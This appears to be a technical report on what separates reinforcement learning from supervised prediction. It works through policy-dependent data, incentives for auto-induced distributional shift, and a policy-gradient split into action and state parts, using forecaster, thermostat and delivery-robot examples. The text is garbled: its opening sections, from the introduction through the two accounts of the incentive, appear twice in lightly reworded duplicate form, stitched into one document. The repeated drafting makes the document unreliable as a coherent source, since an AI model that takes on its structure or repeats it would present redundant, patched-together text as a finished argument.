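# Policy-Dependent Data as the Dividing Line Between Reinforcement Learning and Supervised Prediction

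## What changes when the learner affects its own data

Machine learning builds programs that improve with data, without hand-written rules. Two of its main forms are supervised learning and reinforcement learning. A supervised learner receives inputs paired with correct answers, such as scanned characters labeled with the letters they show, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model) until its answers come close to the given ones. A reinforcement learner acts in an environment, which changes, and it receives a number called the reward that measures how well things went, instead of correct answers. For example, a program can learn chess from wins and losses alone.

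People collect a supervised learner's examples, and the learner's behaviour ordinarily doesn't affect them. A reinforcement learner generates its own examples by acting, so a change in its behaviour changes the data it learns from next. This particularly interests researchers in AI safety, who study how AI systems might cause harm. If a system scores better when its data change, it may also score better when the world behind the data changes, and training could then favour behaviour that changes the world in those ways. It is less clear whether this risk comes from the dependence itself or from some other feature of reinforcement learning.

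### A forecaster and a thermostat

For example, one program might forecast rain while another runs the heating in a house. Each morning, the forecaster uses pressure and humidity to estimate the probability of rain the next day. It trains on twenty years of weather records. Changing its parameters changes its forecasts but not those records.

The heating controller reads the indoor temperature every ten minutes and switches the boiler on or off. The temperature reading is the state, and switching the boiler on or off is the action. The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state, usually a probability distribution with adjustable parameters. The state distribution is how often each state occurs when the controller follows a given policy. A policy that runs the boiler all day produces a log of mostly warm readings, while one that rarely runs it produces many cold evening readings.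 Neither log contains much information about the temperatures that are typical under the other policy.

Suppose the reward at each reading is minus the number of degrees between the room temperature and 20°C, minus another 0.5 whenever the boiler runs. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode, say one day. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35.

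The best policy depends on γ. Suppose the room is at 17°C and will be a degree warmer by the next reading if the boiler runs, or a degree colder if it doesn't. Running the boiler lowers the immediate reward by half a point and raises the reward at the next reading by two points. With γ = 0.9, running it is the better choice. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the best policy leaves the boiler off and the house goes cold. Training that credits an action only with its immediate reward is called myopic.

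On-policy methods learn from data that the current policy just produced. Off-policy methods can learn from data that a different policy produced, such as last winter's log from the old thermostat. Fan, Xiao and Huang (2021), in *GDI*, call that other policy the behaviour policy. Whichever policy produced the data determines which states appear in it.

### The two objectives

Write θ for the parameters and E for an average. Supervised learning looks for the θ that gives the lowest expected loss, where the loss ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x) falls from the true answer y:

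$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning looks for the θ that gives the highest expected return, where τ is an episode and R(τ) its return:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D_{\pi_\theta}}\big[R(\tau)\big],\qquad R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t$$

The distribution of weather, D, does not depend on the parameters θ, but the distribution of episodes does, because the policy π helps determine which episodes occur. In *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) explain that in supervised learning the sample distribution stays fixed and the loss changes with the choice of predictor, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function stays fixed and the sample distribution changes with the choice of policy. On-policy training therefore has to keep drawing fresh episodes,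 since each update makes the previous ones slightly out of date. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust θ, also has to account for the effect of θ on which episodes occur, as the policy gradient does.

Whether changing the learner changes the data is a better guide to the distinction between reinforcement learning and supervised prediction than where θ appears in the objective. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues study problems in which all the randomness can be drawn in advance. For the heating controller, that would mean fixing every gust of wind and every opened door before the day starts, so that the day's temperatures can be calculated from the policy. The average is then over a fixed distribution of noise, and θ appears inside the reward, in the same place as in a supervised objective. But even with the noise fixed, a new policy changes the temperatures in the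 house, whereas a new forecaster changes the score but not the rain. This difference remains however the formula is written.

Another confusion comes from the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that a robot's data violate this assumption because they are sequential and correlated, with each action influencing later states and data. The influence of its actions distinguishes the robot from a weather forecaster. The forecaster's records are also correlated, since wet days tend to follow wet days, but the forecaster doesn't affect the weather.

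The forecaster's loss deserves a closer look because much of the later argument turns on it. Let the true chance of rain be q and the forecast p, and let the loss be the squared gap between p and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The expected loss works out as

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

If q is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, and a forecast of 0 has 0.30. Only a forecast equal to q minimizes the expected loss, a property statisticians call strictly proper. This holds as long as the forecast doesn't affect q. If people acted on forecasts in a way that changed q, the last term of the expected loss, q(1−q), would also depend on the forecast p, and the forecaster could lower its loss by making the outcome more certain.

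### How the contrast entered the field

Before machine learning existed, psychologists separated classical conditioning, where an animal's responses have no effect on what happens next, from instrumental conditioning, where they do. Barto and Dietterich (2004) recall that distinction in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* before giving an early and unusually explicit statement of the modern version. Their example is a person who walks around with a mobile phone looking for a signal. Each reading measures the signal at the current spot but doesn't indicate where to go next.

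They draw two differences from this. First, there is no fixed distribution of data points, because the learner chooses where to stand. Second, the learner aims to find the single best spot, whereas a supervised learner tries to be accurate across all spots. A rough map of signal strength would be enough if its peak were in the right place.

Their second example shows how a learner can fail when its training ignores this dependence. A program learns to steer a car by copying an expert driver, a method called behavioural cloning. The expert never puts a wheel off the road, so the training data contain no such states. If one small error takes the car to the edge, the program has no data for the next state and may well crash. Barto and Dietterich point out that a copy which is 99.99% correct on the expert's states can still do arbitrarily badly. Although the training data are fixed, the program's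 outputs determine which states it meets afterwards.

Recent textbooks repeat the point about data, mostly as a practical warning. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that a supervised learner draws on a database, while a reinforcement learner generates its own examples and so risks cycles and local maxima (policies that no small change improves, though better ones exist). Fan and colleagues trace a similar worry to the Deep Q-Network, a well-known system for playing Atari games, whose designers treated the shifting data as a source of instability. Fan and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that a learner that can change its data can also choose better data, and they think this separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the subject, instead attributes the extra difficulty to the large number of assumptions one can make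 about the environment and the agent. All of these discussions concern whether training works, not incentives.

### Incentives that are present, hidden, revealed or pursued

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) supplied the vocabulary for the incentive question. They start from a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by predicting better or by changing who the users are, for example by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict.

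An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The recommender's incentive to drive people away is present whenever some users are easier to predict than others. An incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. A myopic training method can hide the recommender's incentive because it doesn't credit a recommendation for the later benefit of losing a difficult user. An incentive is *pursued* if the learner adopts the behaviour. The learner may not pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, or because it learns an easier way to improve performance instead.

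An incentive is present or absent only relative to a particular score. The myopic heating controller has good reason to run the boiler when judged on the whole day's return, but none when judged on immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues are a little loose about this. They mark the incentive as present in myopic reinforcement learning, but write elsewhere that myopic learners have no incentive to shift the data. The first statement is true for return over time, and the second for immediate reward.

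The vocabulary also distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse. The first is a real channel from the learner's outputs to the world, without which there can be no incentive to influence the world. The second is data that depend on the learner. The third is training that credits the learner for changing those data, which most affects whether the incentive is hidden or revealed. The heating controller trained for the full return has all three. A myopic version is still connected to the boiler and its logged data still depend on its actions, but training no longer credits it for changing those data.

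Such influence is not always bad. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of a coming collision. The desired result is that drivers brake and avoid the crash, which makes the prediction false.

### Two accounts of the incentive

One account, here called the thesis, is that the incentive to shape the world comes from policy-dependent data. If a system's parameters affect which states arise, and training rewards them for doing so, then the system can do well by shaping the world. On this account, the exact form of the score hardly matters. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's dissertation on theoretical models of reinforcement learners, comes close to stating the thesis. Aslanides writes that training data now depend on the system's actions and that "we thus introduce agency to the learning problem". However, a few lines later he also replaces the loss function with a reward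 signal, so the passage does not settle which change introduces agency.

The rival account is that the difference lies in the score, since a predictor is scored on how well it matches a target and a reward-maximiser on how much reward it gets. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates this view. It describes prediction as getting y right from x, while reinforcement learning adds an input u for the policy to choose and a reward r for it to maximise. The differences in data and score are often presented together, as in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), where data come from interaction and a reward function replaces the loss.

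Maximising reward rather than minimising loss does not by itself distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning. Barto and Dietterich note that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement-learning task by treating small losses as large rewards. They also write the phone user's problem as a loss, the regret R(x*) − R(x), which is the signal at the best spot minus the signal at the chosen one. People rarely use this loss because measuring it requires already knowing the best spot.

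*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) presents reinforcement learning as supervised learning with a more general kind of score, and treats data collection as a separate problem. As an example, Jaeger and Geiger trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The network learned to predict the reward for each label and chose the label with the highest prediction. It reached 95.4% accuracy, against 95.1% for ordinary supervised training. This system has states, actions and rewards, but no label it gives can change the next picture, so it cannot gain reward by influencing its data.

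A stronger version of the rival view is limited to prediction error. Under a strictly proper loss, the best output is the true probability, so the learner has no incentive to favor one outcome over another. I find this version hard to dismiss, but it assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, which is the condition the thesis uses to define supervised prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2019 paper, gives an example where this assumption fails, a stock-price forecaster whose published forecasts move the price.

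## What changes when the learner affects its own data

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are two of the main forms of machine learning, in which programs improve with data instead of following hand-written rules. A supervised learner receives inputs paired with correct answers, such as scanned characters and the letters they show, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model) until its own answers are close to the correct ones. A reinforcement learner acts in an environment without being given correct answers. The environment changes, and a number called the reward records how well things went. For example, a program can learn chess this way from wins and losses alone.

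People collect a supervised learner's examples, and the learner's behaviour doesn't ordinarily affect them. A reinforcement learner generates its own examples by acting, so a change in its behaviour changes the data it learns from next. This interests AI safety researchers because a system that scores better when its data change may also score better when the world behind the data changes. Training could then favour behaviour that changes the world. It is less clear whether this risk comes from the dependence itself or from some other feature of reinforcement learning.

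### A forecaster and a thermostat

Consider a program that forecasts rain and another that runs the heating in a house. Each morning the forecasting program uses pressure and humidity to estimate the probability of rain the next day. It trains on twenty years of weather records. Changing its parameters changes its forecasts but not the records.

The heating controller reads the indoor temperature (the state) every ten minutes and switches the boiler on or off (the action). The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state, usually a probability distribution with adjustable parameters. The state distribution is how often each state comes up when the controller follows a given policy. A policy that runs the boiler all day produces a log full of warm rooms, while one that hardly runs it produces a log full of cold evenings, so the log from one policy contains little information about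 a typical day under the other.

Suppose the reward at each reading is minus the number of degrees between the room and 20°C, minus another 0.5 whenever the boiler runs. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode, such as one day. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

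The best policy here depends on γ. Suppose the room is at 17°C and will be a degree warmer at the next reading if the boiler runs, or a degree cooler if it doesn't. Running the boiler loses half a point now and gains two points at the next reading. With γ = 0.9, running it is worthwhile. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the best policy leaves the boiler off and the house goes cold. Training that credits an action only with its immediate reward is called myopic training.

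The source of the log is a separate choice. On-policy methods learn from data the current policy has just produced. Off-policy methods can learn from data that a different policy produced, such as last winter's log from the old thermostat. That other policy, which *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) calls the behaviour policy, determines which states end up in the data.

### The two objectives

Write θ for the parameters and E for an average. Supervised learning looks for the θ that gives the lowest expected loss, where the loss ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x) falls from the true answer y:

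$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning looks for the θ that gives the highest expected return, where τ is an episode and R(τ) its return:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D_{\pi_\theta}}\big[R(\tau)\big],\qquad R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t$$

The distribution of weather, D, does not depend on θ, but the distribution of episodes does, because the policy π helps determine which episodes occur. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that in supervised learning the sample distribution stays fixed and the loss changes with the choice of predictor, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function stays fixed and the sample distribution changes with the choice of policy. On-policy training therefore has to keep drawing fresh episodes, since each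 update makes the previous ones slightly out of date. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust θ, also has to account for the effect of θ on which episodes occur.

Whether the learner changes its own data is a better guide to the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised prediction than the position of θ in the formula, because the formula can be rewritten. Wang and colleagues study problems in which all the randomness can be drawn in advance. For the heating controller, that would mean fixing every gust of wind and every opened door before the day starts, so that the day's temperatures can be calculated from the policy. The average is then over a fixed distribution of noise, and θ appears inside the reward, much as it does in a supervised objective. However the formula is written, a new policy still gives the house different temperatures under the same noise,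 whereas a new forecaster gets a different score on the same rain.

Another confusion comes from the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because its data are sequential and correlated, with each action influencing later states and data. But correlation alone does not distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised prediction. The forecaster's records are also correlated, because wet days tend to follow wet days, but the forecasts do not affect the weather. The robot's actions do affect the data it later receives.

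The forecaster's loss deserves a closer look. Let the true chance of rain be q and the forecast p, and let the loss be the squared gap between p and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The expected loss works out as

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

If the true probability q is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, and a forecast of 0 has 0.30. Only a forecast equal to q minimizes the expected loss, and statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. The property depends on the forecast not affecting q, but a forecast can change q when people act on it.

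### How the contrast entered the field

Before machine learning existed, psychologists separated classical conditioning, where an animal's responses have no effect on what happens next, from instrumental conditioning, where they do. Barto and Dietterich (2004) mention that distinction in their chapter *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, which also gives an early and unusually explicit statement of the modern one. In their example, a person walks around with a mobile phone looking for a signal. Each reading rates the present spot but doesn't show where to go next.

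Someone searching for the spot with the strongest signal differs from a supervised learner in two ways. The data points have no fixed distribution, because the person chooses where to stand. The person also needs to find only the best spot, whereas a supervised learner has to be accurate across all of them. A rough map of signal strength would be enough, as long as its peak was in the right place.

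A second example shows what happens when training ignores the learner's effect on its data. In behavioural cloning, a program learns to steer a car by copying an expert driver. The expert never puts a wheel off the road, so the training data contain no off-road states. If a small error takes the car off the road, the program has no data on what to do there and may well crash. Barto and Dietterich point out that a copy which is 99.99% correct on the expert's states can still do arbitrarily badly. Although the training data are fixed, the program's outputs determine which states it meets when driving.

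Recent textbooks repeat the point that a reinforcement learner affects its own data, mostly as a practical warning. In *Learning to Play* (2026), the supervised learner draws on a database, while the reinforcement learner generates its own examples and risks cycles and local maxima (policies that no small change improves, though better ones exist). Fan and colleagues attribute a similar worry to the designers of the Deep Q-Network, a well-known system for playing Atari games, who treated the shifting data as a source of instability. Fan and colleagues see it as an advantage, because a learner that can change its data can also get better data. In their view, this separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the subject, instead attributes the extra difficulty to the large number of assumptions one can make about the environment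 and the agent. These discussions all concern whether training works and hardly address incentives.

### Incentives that are present, hidden, revealed or pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides useful vocabulary for describing learners that affect their own data. The paper starts with a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The score can rise because the predictions improve or because the mix of users changes, for example if those whose clicks are hard to predict leave.

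An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and otherwise absent. The recommender has an incentive to drive people away as soon as some users are easier to predict than others. An incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. Myopic training can hide the recommender's incentive, because the benefit of losing a hard-to-predict user comes later and isn't credited to the recommendation that drove them away. An incentive is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. A learner may not pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, or because it learns an easier way to improve performance instead.

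An incentive is present or absent only with respect to a particular score. Running the boiler increases the whole day's return but never the immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues are a little loose about this. They mark the incentive as present in myopic reinforcement learning, but elsewhere write that myopic learners have no incentive to shift the data. Both statements are true, but they refer to different scores.

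The vocabulary also separates things that people tend to confuse. An incentive to influence the world can be present only if there is a real channel from the learner's outputs to the world. Whether the incentive is revealed depends largely on whether training credits the learner for changing its data, and data can depend on the learner without any such credit. The heating controller trained on the full return has the channel, the dependent log and the credit. Setting γ to 0 removes the credit but leaves the channel and the dependent log in place.

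This kind of influence is not always bad. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of a coming collision. If it works, drivers brake and avoid the crash, which makes the prediction false.

### Two accounts of where the incentive comes from

On one account, the thesis of this report, agency comes from policy-dependent data. If a learner's parameters affect which states arise, and training credits them for that effect, then the learner can do well by changing the world, and the exact form of the score hardly matters. Aslanides (2016) comes close to stating this in *AIXIJS*, a master's dissertation on general models of reinforcement learners. The training data now depend on the system's actions, he writes, and "we thus introduce agency to the learning problem". But a few lines later he also replaces the loss function with a reward signal, so it is unclear from the passage which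 of the two changes introduces agency.

On the rival account, the difference lies in how the learner is scored. Training on prediction error favours outputs that match something outside the model, while training on reward favours whatever raises the reward. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) draws roughly this distinction, describing prediction as getting y right from x and reinforcement learning as adding an input u that the policy chooses and a reward r to maximise. Other works mention both differences together, as in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), where the data come from interaction and a reward function replaces the loss.

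The simplest way to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning, by whether the learner maximises reward or minimises loss, fails because each goal can be rewritten as the other. Barto and Dietterich note that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement-learning task by treating small losses as large rewards. They also write the phone user's problem as a loss, the regret R(x*) − R(x), which is the signal at the best spot minus the signal at the chosen one. Few people use this loss, because measuring it requires already knowing the best spot.

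*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) presents reinforcement learning as supervised learning with a more general kind of score, and treats data collection as a separate problem. As an example, Jaeger and Geiger trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The network learned to predict the reward for each label and chose the label with the highest prediction. It reached 95.4% accuracy, against 95.1% for the usual supervised loss. This system has states, actions and rewards, but it cannot increase its reward by influencing its data, because the labels it chooses don't affect the next picture.

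A better version of the rival view concerns only prediction error. Under a strictly proper loss, the best output is the true probability, so the loss does not favour one outcome over another. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the forecast not affecting the outcome, which is the thesis's own condition. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) includes a case where that condition fails, a stock-price forecaster whose forecasts affect trading.

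The two accounts disagree about mixed cases. If a system is trained on prediction error but its predictions shape its later data, the thesis implies that it can have an incentive to influence the world, while the rival account implies that it has none. These conclusions are reversed for a system trained on reward from a log that never changes. The first case is not unusual. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes supervised learning as reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward and one-step episodes, and adds that the concerns of reinforcement learning apply as soon as someone deploys the model and updates it on new data.

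Some current safety proposals remove both policy-dependent data and reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that forecasts agents and their actions without having goals of its own. Its training would use only a fixed dataset and a prior (a set of starting probabilities), and the consequences of its answers after deployment would never feed back as a training signal. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance. Instead of a reward, the training objective measures how far the model is from the probabilities that the data and the prior support. Even if such a system succeeded completely, its success would not show which of the two removed elements had been the problem.

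## How a policy gradient credits changes in the visited states

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by estimating the gradient of its expected return and moving the parameters a small step along it. Changing the parameters affects the return through both the actions the policy takes in each state and the states it visits. If the gradient includes the effect of the change in visited states, training credits the learner for changing its own data. Some methods include all of this effect, while others include only part of it or none.

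A small example is enough to tell these methods apart. A delivery robot reaches a junction. With probability p it steers onto a side road, and otherwise it drives straight on. Steering earns 0 now and leads to a road where the robot will earn 1. Driving straight on earns 0.2 now and leads to a dead end where it will earn 0. The episode then ends. Without discounting, the expected return is

$$J(p)=0.2(1-p)+p=0.2+0.8p$$

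A robot that never steers earns 0.2 per episode, and one that always steers earns 1. The slope of J is +0.8 at every value of p, so a correct gradient always points toward more steering.

### From episodes to a gradient

The expected return is a sum over possible episodes, each weighted by its probability. The parameters θ affect how likely an episode is, but the return R(τ) of any particular episode τ is a fixed number. The gradient is therefore

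$$\nabla J=\sum_\tau \nabla P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

A robot can't estimate this sum by driving around, because driving produces averages weighted by P and the formula contains ∇P instead. The log-derivative identity solves the problem. The derivative of ln P is ∇P/P, so ∇P equals P∇ln P, and the sum becomes an average over episodes that the robot can sample:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\ln P_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

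The next step is to expand the probability of an episode. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) writes it as the probability of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state:

$$P_\theta(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting probability and the transition probabilities don't contain θ, so their derivatives are zero, and only the policy's terms remain:

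$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The REINFORCE algorithm updates the policy using a sampled estimate of this expression and needs no model of where each action leads.

The derivative of the log-probability with respect to p is 1/p after the robot steers and −1/(1−p) after it drives straight on. Suppose p is 0.1 and the robot completes ten typical episodes. It steers in one, which contributes 1 × 10 = 10. It drives straight on in the other nine, which contribute 0.2 × (−1.11) each and −2 in total. The average over the ten episodes is 8/10 = 0.8, which is the slope of J.

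The transition probabilities, which describe how actions change the world, drop out of the formula but still affect the gradient, because they determine which episodes occur and so which returns enter the average. If a road crew rerouted the side road to the dead end, steering would earn nothing. The formula would be the same, but the average would be −0.2 and the robot would learn to drive straight on.

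The transition probabilities drop out only when the gradient is estimated with the log-derivative method. Wang and colleagues instead draw all the randomness before the episode starts and differentiate the return through the states. For a heating controller with a continuous setting, that calculation would need to include how much an extra unit of heat raises the next temperature. Both methods have the same objective and give the same credit for a warmer room, but the log-derivative method obtains that credit from sampled returns and the other from the derivative of the dynamics.

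One further simplification leads to the standard form. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, and their contribution averages to zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. Each action therefore needs credit only for the rewards from its own step onwards. The expected sum of those rewards, given the state and the action, is the action value Q. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) gives the version for episodes of fixed length, with a separate Q for each step h:

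$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\,Q_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

### The action part and the state part

The same return can also be written as a sum over states. Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to state s in an episode, with a visit at step t counting γ^t if the designer discounts later rewards. Then

$$J=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, use a compact version of this formula, in which the return is the distribution over states and actions multiplied by the rewards. Both d and π depend on the parameters, so the product rule gives two terms:

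$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)}_{\text{action part}}+\underbrace{\sum_s\nabla d(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)}_{\text{state part}}$$

The action part of the gradient treats the states as fixed data. It keeps the state distribution fixed and accounts only for the change in what the policy does in each state. The state part accounts for the change in how often the policy visits each state.

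For the robot, the expected number of visits is 1 for the junction, p for the side road and 1−p for the dead end. At the junction, raising p moves probability from an action that earns 0.2 to one that earns 0, so the action part is −0.2. Raising p also increases visits to the side road, which is worth 1, and reduces visits to the dead end, which is worth 0, so the state part is +1.0. The total is +0.8, as before.

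Training on the action part alone would therefore lower p until the robot never steered, and its return would fall towards 0.2 when it could have been 1. The robot would still be generating its own data, and each lower value of p would add more dead ends to the log, but training wouldn't count those dead ends against driving straight on. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to steer is still present, because steering improves the return, but this training rule hides it.

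The state part is zero when no action can change which states come next. This holds for the image classifier that Jaeger and Geiger trained on a reward, and for a language model trained on single replies to a fixed list of prompts.

At the other extreme, the state part can be the whole gradient. Wang and colleagues study rewards that depend only on the state. With such a reward, shifting probability from one action to another doesn't change the present reward, so the action part is exactly zero. An example is a heating controller with no penalty for running the boiler. Its reward at each reading depends on the current temperature, and the boiler can change only later temperatures, so the controller would learn nothing if training held the state distribution fixed.

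A loss on predictions splits in the same way when the predictions affect what happens.

### Where the policy gradient theorem puts the state part

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the result that most later methods build on, known as the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

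This formula has no ∇d term. As Sutton and colleagues write, "the effect of policy changes on the distribution of states does not appear". Policy gradients still give credit for changing the state distribution, though readers can easily take the quotation to mean otherwise. The credit comes through Q, which includes the later rewards that an action leads to, while the action part above uses only the immediate reward r.

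The proof starts from the value V(s) of a state, which is the average of Q over the policy's actions there. Its gradient has one term for the change in action probabilities and one for the change in Q. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The reward function and transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so Q changes only through the next state's value, whose gradient has the same two terms. Repeating this substitution along the episode leaves only terms of the form ∇π·Q, each weighted by the discounted probability of being in that state at that step. For each state s, these weights add up to d(s) over all steps.

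It is possible to go further and find the state part exactly. The visits to a state s′ come from episodes that start there and from moves into it:

$$d(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Differentiating this equation, multiplying by V(s′) and summing over all states makes the inherited changes cancel, because V satisfies a matching equation of its own. What remains is

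$$\sum_s\nabla d(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a)-r(s,a)\big]$$

The left side is the state part. The right side uses the difference between an action's full value and its immediate reward, Q−r, and contains no gradient of the state distribution. The action part uses r, so adding the two parts gives the Q in the theorem. The three versions for the robot at the junction are as follows.

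| | Change in probability as p rises | Immediate reward r | Later value Q−r | Full value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive straight on | −1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the gradient | | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

The theorem's form is popular because it makes the gradient easy to estimate. A program that samples states by following the current policy can average ∇π·Q over those states without working out how the state distribution changes with θ. Sutton and colleagues prefer the form for this reason.

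But the program needs Q and usually has to learn it. Actor-critic methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate Q while the policy (the actor) learns from those estimates. If the critic's estimates of later rewards are wrong, the policy gets the wrong credit for reaching later states. Suppose the robot's critic has learned only the immediate rewards, so it assigns 0 to steering and 0.2 to driving straight on. The actor's update is −0.2, and the robot learns not to steer.

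Wen and colleagues show that the actor's objective falls short of the true return by the critic's residual, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits. The residual is the immediate reward plus the critic's value for what follows, minus the critic's value for the current action. In the robot's case, it is 1 for steering and 0 everywhere else. The robot steers with probability p, so the gap is p and its slope is +1.0, which is the missing state part. A faulty critic can therefore remove some of the credit for later states without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues also added estimates of the gap to soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous control, as a correction. They report that it can improve final performance and reduce the amount of data needed, on a small tabular problem and on control tasks that require neural networks.

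### Estimating the state part directly

A program can also estimate the change in the state distribution. Morimura (2008), in *Efficient Task-independent Reinforcement Learning Methods based on Policy Gradient*, starts from the split of the gradient into an action part and a state part and develops a method for learning ∇ln d(s), which measures how sensitive the frequency of state s is to the policy parameters. In his setting, the process runs forever, the objective is the average reward per step, and d(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s.

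Morimura's method works backwards from a state to the actions that led to it. If a state often follows an action, making that action more likely makes the state more common. ∇ln d(s) is the expected value of ∇ln π for the action that came just before, plus ∇ln d for the state in which the policy took it. Applying this rule repeatedly gives a sum over past actions. The sum for the robot's side road has one term, 1/p, because steering is the only way to get there. For the dead end it is −1/(1−p). Weighted by how often each road occurs, the side road contributes p × (1/p) × 1 and the dead end contributes nothing, so the state part is +1.0.

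Q and Morimura's quantity therefore assign the same credit, but Q adds up the rewards that follow an action, while Morimura's quantity adds up the ∇ln π terms of the actions that preceded a rewarded state. Morimura's method never needs a value function. *Derivatives of logarithmic stationary distributions for policy gradient reinforcement learning* (2010) points out that the method can set γ to 0 and still estimate the gradient of the average reward.

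This may sound strange, because a program with γ = 0 ought to be myopic. Morimura's formula for the average reward ρ explains it. Write Q_γ and V_γ for values that discount later rewards by γ. Then

$$\nabla \rho=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_\gamma(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nabla d(s)\,V_\gamma(s)$$

The total is the same for every γ below 1, but γ determines how it is divided among the terms. Suppose the robot returns to the junction after every trip and repeats the example forever. Morimura assumes an aperiodic process, and this loop is periodic, but the identity requires only steady long-run frequencies. The terms per trip are as follows.

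| γ | Term with Q_γ | Term with ∇d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 0.99 | +0.79 | +0.01 | +0.8 |

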